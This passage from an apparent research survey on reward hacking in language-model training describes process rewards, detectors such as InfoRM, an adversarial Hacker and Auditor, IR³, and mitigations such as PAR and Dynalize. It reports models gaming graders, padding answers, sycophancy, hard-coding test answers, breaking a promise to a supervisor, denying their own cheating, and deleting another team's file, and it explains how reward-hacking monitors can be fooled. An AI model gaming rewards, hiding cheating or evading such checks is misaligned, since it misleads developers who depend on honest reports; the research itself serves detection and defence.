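Another formula had the opposite effect, and the policy learned to put its entire solution into a single step. The formula gave each correct step in a K-step solution a reward of 1/K, then subtracted the mean reward of all steps in the group. It credited each step with its own result plus those of all later steps. If the mean is 0.1, a correct ten-step solution earns 10 × (0.1 − 0.1) = 0 in total, while a correct one-step solution earns 0.9 before scaling.

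Scoring a solution by its worst step, known as min-form credit, would remove the incentive to pad, because adding correct steps can't raise the minimum. But a policy could still merge everything into one step if the reward model then missed errors, so something other than the policy would need to control how solutions are divided into steps.

Finer credit did help when Rahman and colleagues used it more cautiously. Their most successful version reinforced only the steps judged correct in good solutions and discouraged only the steps judged incorrect in bad ones. It averaged 44% accuracy on three tests, compared with about 41% when the final verdict was applied to every token. Without a penalty on the number of steps, however, this version also led to longer and longer solutions, and the reward model detected few of the errors in them.

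Judging each step also did not make the final verdict harder to exploit. Before Rahman and colleagues added rules about format, policies learned to append an unrelated problem that they could solve, and the reward models approved the whole response. Policies trained on verdicts from the two models that judged each step reached a perfect reward within 50 to 100 training steps, while their accuracy on a standard test fell almost to zero. With a model that judged only the final answer, the same collapse happened at about step 400. After the rules were added, a reward model that explained its judgement of each step produced the best results.

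### When a process reward keeps an agent from finishing

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) reports the clearest test of a process reward in a long task. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to edit film trailers by inspecting footage, calling tools and submitting a result. A program scored some tasks, using measures such as how well the chosen shots matched those in the real trailer. For other tasks, another language model judged all or part of the result. The study therefore falls between preference training and fully verifiable tasks.

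One version of the agent received only a score for the finished work. In another, a language model also rated every turn, and the advantage of a turn was

outcome advantage + λ × process advantage

with λ fixed at 0.5. A third version used the same formula but reduced λ to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50.

| Training reward | Overall score | Runs cut off before finishing | Tool calls per run |
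|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.3% | 52 |
| Outcome and fixed process reward | 0.334 | 44.1% | 166 |
| Outcome and decaying process reward | 0.447 | 6.2% | 100 |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent looked at more footage and reasoned at greater length, but it often used up its budget before submitting anything. A judge rating one turn at a time may find another look at the footage reasonable every time, even when the agent should be finishing.

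Scores computed by a program confirmed the damage. On the shot-selection task, the score fell from 0.821 with outcome rewards alone to 0.482 with the fixed process reward. Selecting every available shot would have scored 0.478.

Process rewards helped most in the longest task, which involved sound and transitions. Outcome training raised the score from 0.152 to 0.201, and the decaying process reward raised it to 0.293. Zhao and colleagues suggest that one score per run is least informative when good and bad turns are mixed together. In this task, their judge rated 17% of the untrained model's turns as good and 36% as bad, while in the shorter tasks good turns far outnumbered bad ones. This fits the coarse-label view, but the improvement is less certain than the harm in the shot-selection task. There were only 26 test cases, and the language model that scored them also supplied the outcome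 reward during training, so the policy may have learned some of that model's preferences.

More detailed feedback sometimes made the agent worse. Zhao and colleagues also trained it to match, token by token, the predictions of a copy of itself that had extra information. When the copy had the reference answer, the agent's overall score was 0.277, slightly below the untrained model's 0.284. When the copy had suggestions for each turn, the score fell to 0.044.

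The decaying weight worked because the agent could learn useful habits from the process reward and then train on the outcome alone. The same schedule in preference training would still need a reliable outcome reward. After the process reward had faded, the policy would keep optimising the reward model's score for the whole response, including any bias towards length, formatting or agreement that the reward model had learned.

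## Can reward hacking be detected during training?

A policy's proxy reward rises during training both when its answers improve and when it exploits the reward model's mistakes. If its stories score 2 points higher than they did earlier in the run, the increase could come from better plots or from adding the word "galactic". A detector therefore needs information beyond the score, such as an independent judgement of quality, the reward model's internal state, examples of known hacks, or experiments on the policy itself.

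### Independent measures

Developers can save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training and score each checkpoint's answers with a measure that training does not optimise. If that measure falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, the policy is probably hacking. This check can reveal hacks that developers did not anticipate. For example, Baldo and colleagues' policy scored lower on a benchmark as it filled its stories with the word "galactic", a habit that few people would have thought to test for.

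Fresh human labels are the most direct measure, but they are slow to collect. Suppose a policy has passed its peak, and people now prefer an earlier checkpoint's answers 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the decline at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 780 comparisons. CH-Wang and colleagues recorded 419 seconds per pair, so one check would take about 90 hours of work. New raters can also miss the same errors as the old ones. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved more wrong answers after the model was trained.

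A second reward model is cheaper, but it may overrate the same answers if it learned from the same labels. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use this to explain why a defence based on disagreement between reward models did poorly in their tests.

They also found that the best time to check depends on the hack. They tracked Llama 3.1 8B's true performance during training for three known hacks: sycophancy, excessive length and code gaming (passing visible tests by hard-coding the answers or changing the tests). For length, true performance peaked early and then declined. For code gaming, it collapsed abruptly once the model learned the exploit. For sycophancy, it rose with the proxy reward for much of training before the two diverged, so early checks would have shown no problem.

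### Outliers in a compressed space

InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for hacking inside the reward model. An ordinary reward model can use any detail of a response to compute its score. InfoRM first compresses the response into a short list of numbers, the latent representation, and charges for the information they carry:

loss = preference loss + c × information cost

The preference loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and c sets the price of information. In the standard form of this technique, called a variational information bottleneck, each latent number is a random draw with mean m and standard deviation s, and its cost is

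½ × (m² + s² − 1 − log s²)

A number with m = 0 and s = 1 for every response carries no information about the response and adds no penalty. One with m = 2 and s = 0.5 adds a penalty of about 2.3. The reward model therefore keeps a feature only if the feature improves predictions of the raters' choices by more than the penalty it adds. This should remove much of the linguistic noise that Yu and colleagues described, but a shortcut that predicts the labels well, such as length, can survive.

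The score depends only on the latent numbers, so a hack can't raise the score without changing them. Miao and colleagues found that hacked responses tended to lie far from the original policy's responses in the latent space. Their first measure groups the trained policy's responses into clusters and adds up each cluster's size times its distance from the nearest original response. A later version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely normal responses vary in each direction. For example, a shift of 3 units is suspicious in a direction where normal responses have a standard deviation of 1, but unremarkable where the standard deviation is 3.

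InfoRM doesn't need a list of known hacks, so it could flag one that nobody anticipated. But the evidence comes mainly from familiar failures, such as refusing harmless requests out of excessive caution. An outlier is also just an unusual response, not necessarily a hack. A policy that learned to write much better answers might produce outliers too, while the friendly answer with the fridge tip could look normal. Someone still has to read the flagged responses and decide what, if anything, is wrong with them.

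### Training an auditor against a hacker

Adversarial Reward Auditing adds a model that searches for hacks. It trains two models against a fixed reward model. The Hacker is a copy of the language model that learns through PPO to earn high scores without detection. The Auditor is a small classifier that takes the reward model's internal state, just before the final score, and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. The Hacker's reward is

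r(y) + λ log A(y)

minus the usual KL penalty. With λ = 1, a response that the Auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine loses only 0.1 points, while one it considers 5% likely to be genuine loses 3. The Auditor trains on the Hacker's latest responses and on older ones that it failed to catch.

Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may be good, so Beigi and colleagues need a way to choose examples of exploitation. For each prompt they have a preferred and a rejected answer, and they compute

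suspicion = (1 − C) × G

C measures how closely the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's response matches the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one, in the reward model's internal space. G is the amount by which the Hacker's score exceeds the preferred answer's, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. If the rejected answer scores 0.2, the preferred answer 0.6 and the Hacker's response 1.0, then G is 1. The suspicion is then 0.1 if C is 0.9, and 0.8 if C is 0.2.

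This rule depends on the raters' preferences. If they preferred the friendly answer with the fridge tip, a response that went further in the same direction would look genuine. Beigi and colleagues partly address this by checking the preferred answers against task-specific measures of quality, but they acknowledge that flaws in the preference data may need other remedies.

They tested the Auditor on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all of which the reward model had scored above 0.85:

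| Detector | Average score, genuine | Average score, exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The reward model's near-tie follows from how the responses were chosen, but the Auditor's advantage over GPT-4 suggests that the reward model's internal state contains information about exploitation that is missing from its score. Liu and colleagues' edits to reward models also suggested this.

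The Auditor might have learned only to measure C, since C helped choose its training examples. Beigi and colleagues tested this using the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit. The full method had an average AUC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Without C it still reached 0.78, whereas a detector based only on the preference direction reached 0.64. They then built a test set in which C was misleading because the genuine responses had low C and the exploits had high C. On this set, the Auditor's AUC was 0.79, while the direction-only detector's fell to 0.43.

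These controls rule out that shortcut, but the Auditor may still have partly learned to recognise the Hacker's style, because its genuine examples came from the preference dataset and its exploits came from the Hacker. The 500 genuine test responses came from the same pool as the genuine training examples. Good answers written by the policy itself would be a harder test.

Beigi and colleagues report that the Auditor misclassified 4% to 7% of genuine responses and 5% to 9% of exploits, depending on the hack. These error rates would imply an AUC of at least 0.85 on the same responses, so the AUC tests must have used harder responses.

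Even these error rates would make individual flags unreliable early in training. For sycophancy, the Auditor wrongly flagged 6.8% of genuine responses and missed 8.6% of exploits. If 1% of the policy's responses are exploits, only about one flag in eight is correct. The share of flagged responses is more useful, because it rises from 6.8% to about 7.6% as exploits go from none to 1%. Detecting that rise reliably takes about 15,000 responses from each checkpoint, which is feasible for a classifier but not for human raters. The error rates must also stay the same as the policy changes.

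### Using the auditor in training

Beigi and colleagues then used the Auditor to reduce rewards during ordinary RLHF:

new reward = r(y) × A(y)^γ

With γ = 2, a response keeps 79% of its reward if the Auditor gives it an 89% probability of being genuine, and about 4% if the probability is 21%. The rewards must be positive, since shrinking a negative reward would raise an exploit's score. On Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary PPO raised the sycophancy rate from 34.1% to 67.6%, whereas training with the Auditor raised it only to 36.4%, with almost no loss of helpfulness. With InfoRM, the sycophancy rate was 43.7%, but helpfulness was 14 points lower than with PPO. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses, without an Auditor, gave a sycophancy rate of 43.1%.

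This is good evidence that the Auditor's signal is useful, although an Auditor that mainly favoured text resembling the preference dataset might have had a similar effect. But as with Shapira and colleagues' penalty for sycophancy, the policy can learn to exploit the Auditor's mistakes. Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor at this stage and argue that training it against the Hacker has made it robust. A developer could instead keep a second Auditor out of the policy's training and use it only for monitoring.

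Testing Auditors on hacks they had not trained on gives the best indication of how the method would handle an unfamiliar hack. Auditors trained on sycophancy and length detected each other's exploits with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. When either the training or the test involved code gaming, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62. The method can therefore recognise a new hack that resembles an old one, but it may miss an unrelated one almost entirely. The test was also limited to three hacks that the researchers had chosen in advance.

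### Reconstructing what training rewarded

Another approach starts from the trained policy. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to infer what training rewarded by comparing the policy's responses before and after RLHF. They need neither the original reward model nor the training logs, because the relation behind DPO links the reward to the change in each response's probability. If training doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another, it must have favoured the first. IR³ estimates this reward from samples, by training a network to identify the one response in a set of five that came from the trained policy. The probability it assigns to response i is

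e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + … + e^(r_5))

If the network gives the trained policy's response a reward of 2 and the other four a reward of 0, this probability is 65%, compared with 20% for a random guess.

The researchers tested the method on five known reward models, each of which they had used to train Llama 2 7B. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and original rewards was 0.81 to 0.89. They then trained new policies on the reconstructed rewards, and GPT-4 rated their answers above the original policies' answers in 46% to 49% of comparisons. The reconstructed rewards were close enough to reproduce most of the original policies' behaviour, presumably including some of the reward models' mistakes.

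IR³ next uses a sparse autoencoder to break the reconstructed reward into a sum of contributions from features that a person can interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents each internal state with a small number of active features. Beigi and colleagues then look for features that add unusually large amounts of reward in responses they already know are hacked. Suppose "restates the question" normally adds 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.7 in the hacked responses. That is 3 standard deviations above normal, and the threshold is 2, so IR³ marks the feature as suspicious. GPT-4o then labels the feature based on the passages that activate it most.

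For length, this produced 22 suspicious features in four groups, which included needless caveats and padded lists. For excessive caution, it produced 19 features in three groups, such as standard refusals and hedging. As a detector, the combined contribution of the suspicious features did better than either a high proxy reward or a simple rule designed for each hack:

| Hack | AUC, proxy reward | AUC, simple rule | AUC, IR³ |
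|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial proxy and gold rewards | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Excessive length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

IR³ had examples of each hack, although Beigi and colleagues write that it found the patterns "without being told what to look for". They estimate that a developer would need about 100 to 500 examples, which limits the method's use for unexpected hacks. Without such examples, the reconstructed reward shows what training made more common, but not which of those changes were bad.

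IR³ is also designed for use after training. Applying it to a checkpoint should be possible in principle, since it only needs samples from two versions of the policy, but each check would require fitting another reward network. The IR³ paper describes detection within the training loop as an open challenge.

### Hacks that nobody listed

Unplanned hacks can be so odd that no one would collect examples of them beforehand. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI reward model that gave higher scores to outputs mentioning goblins and similar creatures. The policies trained on it learned to mention them, and new models trained on those policies' outputs learned to do the same.

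A developer could catch this sort of habit by listing the words and phrases that have become much more common since training began and reading a sample of the responses that contain them. "Galactic" would have been near the top of the list in Baldo and colleagues' experiment. But the list would not reveal a factual error phrased in many different ways or a gradual increase in agreement with the user.

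In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, OpenAI researchers Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to turn a reward model into readable scoring criteria. A developer who saw an unexpected criterion could remove its cause before training a policy. But criteria that explain most of the scores could still omit a rare mistake, such as overrating the stock phrase that at first appeared in only one answer in 1,000.

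### Reward-seeking

A model can learn to add goblins to its stories without representing the reward model at all. Other models reason about what a grader, the process that scores their output, is likely to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a joint study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

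Reading a model's written reasoning can miss reward hacking. In evaluations designed to provoke reward-seeking, two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least 7% of transcripts contained such an action without open reasoning about graders. Tests that state a grader's preference in the prompt are also unreliable, because models sometimes recognise the test and do what they expect an evaluator to approve of.

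Højmark and colleagues instead change the model's beliefs through further training. They write thousands of fictional articles, memos and manuals which imply, for example, that OpenAI's grader rewards one way of building a list in Python while users prefer another. A second copy of the model trains on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A − rate of style A when the grader prefers B

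If a model writes in style A 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 50 percentage points toward the grader's preference. The documents must also describe users as having the opposing preference, because a model told only about the grader might adopt its style after inferring that users wanted the same thing.

The researchers applied this test to four checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 altered copies, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader grew over the o3 run, while the balance between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other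 two.

The same dependence appeared in a task that tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the work. After training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents swapped what the grader rewarded and what leadership wanted, it broke its promise 9% of the time. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

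To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues tested models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 points for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that the training had less effect on Kimi. The validation was weaker for a model trained to please users, because the gap still slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations.

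Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the gap could give early warning that a grader is rewarding something its developers did not intend. They have not tested this, and frequent checks would take a lot of compute because of the number of altered copies. A small gap might also mean that the documents did not change the model's beliefs. The evidence that the gap grows during training comes from a single run.

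The test is likely to miss much of the reward hacking in preference training. A policy that has learned to write long, friendly answers because they score well can hack without any belief about a grader, so its gap would be zero. Højmark and colleagues note that a chat model trained with RLHF may be most aware of what is rewarded in conversation, but they tested only coding and agent tasks. A similar experiment could train two copies of a chat model to hold opposite beliefs about whether raters reward agreement, then measure how often each corrects a user's mistake.

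### Falling rates of cheating

Newer models from some developers now cheat much less when a task gives them the chance, but asking a model whether it cheated is evidently a poor way to detect cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models from several companies that exploited bugs in scoring code, even though they disavowed such strategies when asked. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it.

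In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published much lower cheating rates for some models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the company's test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. The test counts tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of a goal and crossing boundaries. One agent freed disk space by deleting a large file that another team was using.

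| Model | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise (the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but that imprecision can't explain a range from below 1% to above 60%. The July result is compatible with low rates, since a model that cheats once in a hundred attempts still counts as having cheated. OpenAI also reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

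These rates don't conflict with the reward-seeking results either, because Højmark and colleagues studied checkpoints without safety training and Gray Swan tested finished models. A finished model could also score well because it recognises a test and infers that the grader rewards honesty. Cheating rates alone aren't enough to distinguish such a model from one that would behave the same way without a grader.

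Gray Swan's test detects visible violations in tasks with a definite goal, so it would not detect a chat model that pads its answers or endorses a user's mistake. These behaviors may still be connected, because one model often learns from several kinds of reward. When Beigi and colleagues trained their Hacker only on code gaming, its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. A model that cheats less on code might therefore also be less sycophantic, but a developer would have to measure sycophancy separately to find out.

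## What limits reward hacking when the labels stay the same?

When quality starts to fall, the simplest remedy is to stop training and keep an earlier checkpoint. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty achieved little more than early stopping. Early stopping only preserves the improvement already made, so many researchers have looked for ways to train for longer, or to reach a higher peak, with the same labels on whole responses.

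### Combining several reward models

A policy that exploits one reward model's mistakes may not fool another reward model trained separately. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this idea in a setup like Gao and colleagues', with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They trained five smaller reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They then tried using the average of the five scores, the lowest of the five, or an average that penalises disagreement:

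average score − λ × variance of the scores

Suppose four models give a response 1 point and the fifth overrates it at 6. The average is 2, so this response beats one that all five models score at 1.5. It loses if responses are ranked by their lowest score, which is 1 here, or by the penalised average with λ = 0.5, which is 0.

With best-of-n sampling, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, even at n = 12,500. The plain average led to it when the team mislabelled a quarter of the pairs to imitate disagreement between raters. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to eliminate it, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

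Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human labels. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. For each task, they fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models per size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, they gave the top score to different responses more than half the time.

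That variety improved results in best-of-n sampling for summaries. Summaries chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for five reward models with the same pretraining and 90% for five with different pretraining.

But all the members of an ensemble can share a mistake. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of the preferred answers contained lists, as did about 8% of the rejected ones. After PPO against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers contained lists. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward measured factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases similar to their training data, but can all extend the same trend far from that data.

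If the errors of any two reward models have a correlation of ρ, averaging k models leaves this share of the error variance:

ρ + (1 − ρ) / k

With ρ = 0.5, five models leave 60% of the variance, and adding more can't reduce it below 50%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the ensemble grows, the policy converges to the one that suits the average reward model, including any bias the ensemble's members share.

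Running five reward models also takes a lot of computation. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, average the models' weights instead of their scores, so training only has to run one network. The models need the same pretraining for their weights to be compatible enough to average. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) saves computation by putting three scoring layers on one shared network. Both methods give up the differences in pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

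### Separating length from quality

Developers can target a shared bias directly if they know what it is. *ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for length, whose sum is trained to predict the raters' choices. Additional loss terms train the length output to correlate with the number of tokens and discourage the quality output from doing so. The policy then trains on the quality output alone. Zhang and colleagues later used a similar design for formatting bias.

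The rank correlation between score and length was 0.42 for an ordinary reward model and 0.01 for *ODIN*'s quality output, while accuracy was only slightly lower, at 69.2% compared with 70.1%. Eight college students compared answers of similar length and preferred those from a policy trained with *ODIN* to those from a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

Much of the length bias appears to have remained. Raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The quality output agreed with them in 82.4% of those pairs, but in only 45.4% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter answer. It therefore chose the longer answer in about 73% of all pairs, more often than the raters did and not much less often than the ordinary reward model, at 78%. One possible reason is that the training loss measures correlation across answers to many different prompts, so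 a tendency to favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt can remain.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that reward rises steeply with length among short answers, then levels off, and sometimes falls slightly for very long ones. A method that assumes a straight line will misestimate this relationship, so they first train a small network to learn the curve. Either approach removes only a bias that a developer has already identified and can measure.

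### Making large scores stop paying

Another way to protect training from a reward model's mistakes is to limit how much any score can earn. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a method called Preference As Reward (PAR):

PAR reward = σ(r − r_ref)

Here r is the reward model's score for the policy's response, and r_ref is its score for a reference response to the same prompt. The result is the probability, predicted by the Bradley–Terry formula, that a rater would prefer the policy's response to the reference. Fu and colleagues average this probability over up to ten references, but a single reference worked about as well.

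Suppose the reference scores 1 point. Raising an answer's score from 1 to 2 increases the PAR reward from 0.50 to 0.73, a gain of 0.23. Raising it from 6 to 7 increases the PAR reward from 0.993 to 0.998, a gain of about 0.004. The second gain is about 55 times smaller, so the policy gets very little extra reward for reaching extreme scores.

Extreme scores are also the least reliable. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the predicted probability roughly matched the win rate measured by another language model until the probability reached about 0.8, after which the win rate suddenly fell. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score just 1.4 points above the reference.

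PAR doesn't distinguish a hack from an improvement. A stock phrase that the reward model overrates by 3 points still raises the PAR reward of an average answer by 0.45, but it spreads much less. In the earlier example, such a phrase went from one answer in 1,000 to 29% of answers. Under PAR it would reach only 3.6%, even with β cut to a quarter to keep the effect of small improvements the same.

Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google with PPO. The table shows how often its answers beat those of the model before PPO, corrected for length:

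| Method | After one pass through the data | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| WARM | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescaling by the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

All the methods reached about the same peak, but the PAR policy stayed there even after a second pass through the data, when WARM and rescaling had declined. PAR therefore makes it easier to stop training at a good point, but a developer who could already recognise the best checkpoint would gain nothing from it. The ODIN policy's answers ended up four times as long as the original model's.

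Ordinary PPO's near-total collapse may be partly due to unstable training. Fu and colleagues suspect that very large rewards prevent PPO's value network from learning properly. When they used GRPO, which has no value network, they saw no reward hacking, and PAR helped only slightly. The original GRPO also undoes some of PAR's compression, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If half the responses in a group score 6 points and half score 7, their advantages are −1 and +1 with or without PAR.

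### Caution where the data are thin

PAR treats two equally high scores alike, even if one rests on thousands of similar comparisons and the other on a single lucky vote. Rashidinejad and Tian (2025), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study the harm that such luck can do in DPO and related methods. They distinguish two kinds:

- **Type I reward hacking:** a poor response looks good by chance, and the policy moves towards it.
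- **Type II reward hacking:** a good response looks bad by chance, and the policy moves away from it.

Suppose a garbled answer about bread appears once in the dataset, and a hurried rater picks it. A policy that starts writing garbled answers shows Type I hacking. Now suppose the policy already gives the correct answer most of the time, but that answer appears in the dataset only once, in a comparison it lost. If training makes the policy give the correct answer less often, that is Type II hacking.

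Rashidinejad and Tian proved that DPO and several of its variants can suffer from both Type I and Type II reward hacking. They constructed problems with three possible answers and rewards between 0 and 1. On these problems, however large the dataset, the methods have at least a 10% chance of producing a policy that falls short of the best available one by more than 0.15 points for Type I and more than 0.1 for Type II. Staying close to the original policy does not prevent this, because a KL penalty does not depend on how much data supports a change. A variant with a chi-squared penalty fails too. Its guarantee covers only comparisons between the original policy's responses, and many datasets contain other models' responses.

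The usual remedy for Type I hacking is pessimism, which means judging each response by a cautious estimate of its quality. If one answer has won 70 of 100 comparisons and another has won its only comparison, the second has the higher raw win rate. But the true win rate could plausibly be as low as about 62% for the first answer and 5% for the second, so a pessimistic method chooses the first.

Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER, searches for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the labels. In practice, its loss resembles DPO's, but it uses the average log-probability per token instead of the total and adds a term that makes the preferred responses more likely.

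Pessimism cannot prevent Type II hacking, since a good answer that lost its only comparison gets an even lower estimate. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore let the labels themselves change during training:

new label = (1 − γ) × old label + γ × label at which the update would be zero

If every comparison of two answers favored the same one, the last term is the policy's current estimate of the probability of that result. Suppose the policy gives the recorded result a 27% chance. The label starts at 100% and drifts towards 27%. If the pair is rare, the label reaches 27% before the policy has moved much, and the policy stops learning from the pair. But the policy learns the recorded preference for a common pair before the label has drifted far.

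They tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Method | About 7,000 pairs | About 61,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.5% | 22.5% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 24.4% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 23.7% |
| POWER with changing labels | 31.5% | 27.0% |

The full method did best on both datasets, but it is less clear that preventing the two kinds of hacking was the reason. SimPO, an earlier method that also averages over tokens, is vulnerable to both kinds according to the proofs, yet it beat plain POWER on the larger dataset. The benchmark also measured only the finished models. Caution about rare responses does not correct a bias that thousands of labels share.

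### Penalties that keep up with the policy

The methods so far use defences chosen before training starts. Dynalize, which Baldo and colleagues introduced in October 2026, adds new ones as the policy develops new hacks. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the policy's recent responses, along with each response's score and whether that score was above the average for its prompt. It looks for bad habits in the above-average responses, since training is reinforcing those, and may write one new penalty. The habit must appear in responses to at least two prompts, and a second check discards any penalty that repeats an existing one.

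A smaller language model checks every response against the current list, and the policy trains on

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A response that scores 2 points and triggers three penalties ends up with 0.5. Dynalize drops a penalty from the list once no sampled response triggers it. GLM 5.2 runs in the background, so training doesn't wait for it.

Baldo and colleagues tested Dynalize on the story-writing task described earlier and on counselling conversations, with a reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences. They measured counselling quality with MindEval, a benchmark scored from 1 to 6. The end figures average the checkpoints from the last 50 of 200 steps:

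| | Counselling, peak | Counselling, end | Stories, peak | Stories, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Dynalize kept quality from falling far and, unlike PAR, also raised its peak. The policy still averaged 0.92 points from the reward model at the end of counselling training, compared with 1.00 without penalties.

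During the counselling run, Dynalize added 20 penalties for habits such as asking several questions at once or explaining the neuroscience behind a simple exercise, and later dropped some of these penalties. Without penalties, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, it rose in the same way until a penalty covered it. By the end of the run, replies showed an average of more than four of the 20 habits without penalties and fewer than two with Dynalize.

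In creative writing, almost every story from the unpenalised policy contained "galactic", and one penalty targeted plots that escalate to a cosmic scale. The policy's private reasoning also became repetitive, although the reward model never scored it. The share of reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also graded both benchmarks, so the scores might reflect its own biases. Baldo and colleagues had two other language models grade the same counselling conversations, and the advantage was at least as large under both. They report no such check for the stories, and no people compared the final policies. Dynalize also can't act on a habit until it is visible in several responses, and it will miss any error that GLM 5.2 fails to detect.

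Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the counselling reward model, using the biases Dynalize had listed. They built about 15,000 new pairs, in which a response that triggered no penalties was ranked above one that triggered at least one, and added them to the original 30,000 or so. When they trained a policy on the new reward model, its MindEval scores again rose and then fell. Most of the habits it developed were new ones.

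This fits the argument in *Reward Bias Substitution* that suppressing one bias redirects optimisation towards others. But the experiment only tested patching the reward model. The new pairs contained no new human judgements, and every winner was a response that the old reward model had scored in roughly the top quarter. Any bias missing from the list could therefore survive or grow stronger.

### Rules and rubrics

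Written rules are easier to inspect than a reward model's weights, and a language model can extract them from existing preference labels. *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) gave 256 comparisons to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and asked it to explain why the preferred answer was better. DeepSeek-R1 then turned its reasoning into rules and merged the duplicates, which left 1–2% of the original number. One of the rules requires "conciseness by eliminating redundancy".

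During training, a small Llama model decides whether each response satisfies each rule, and the policy receives

reward model's score + 10 × (share of rules satisfied) − 7.5

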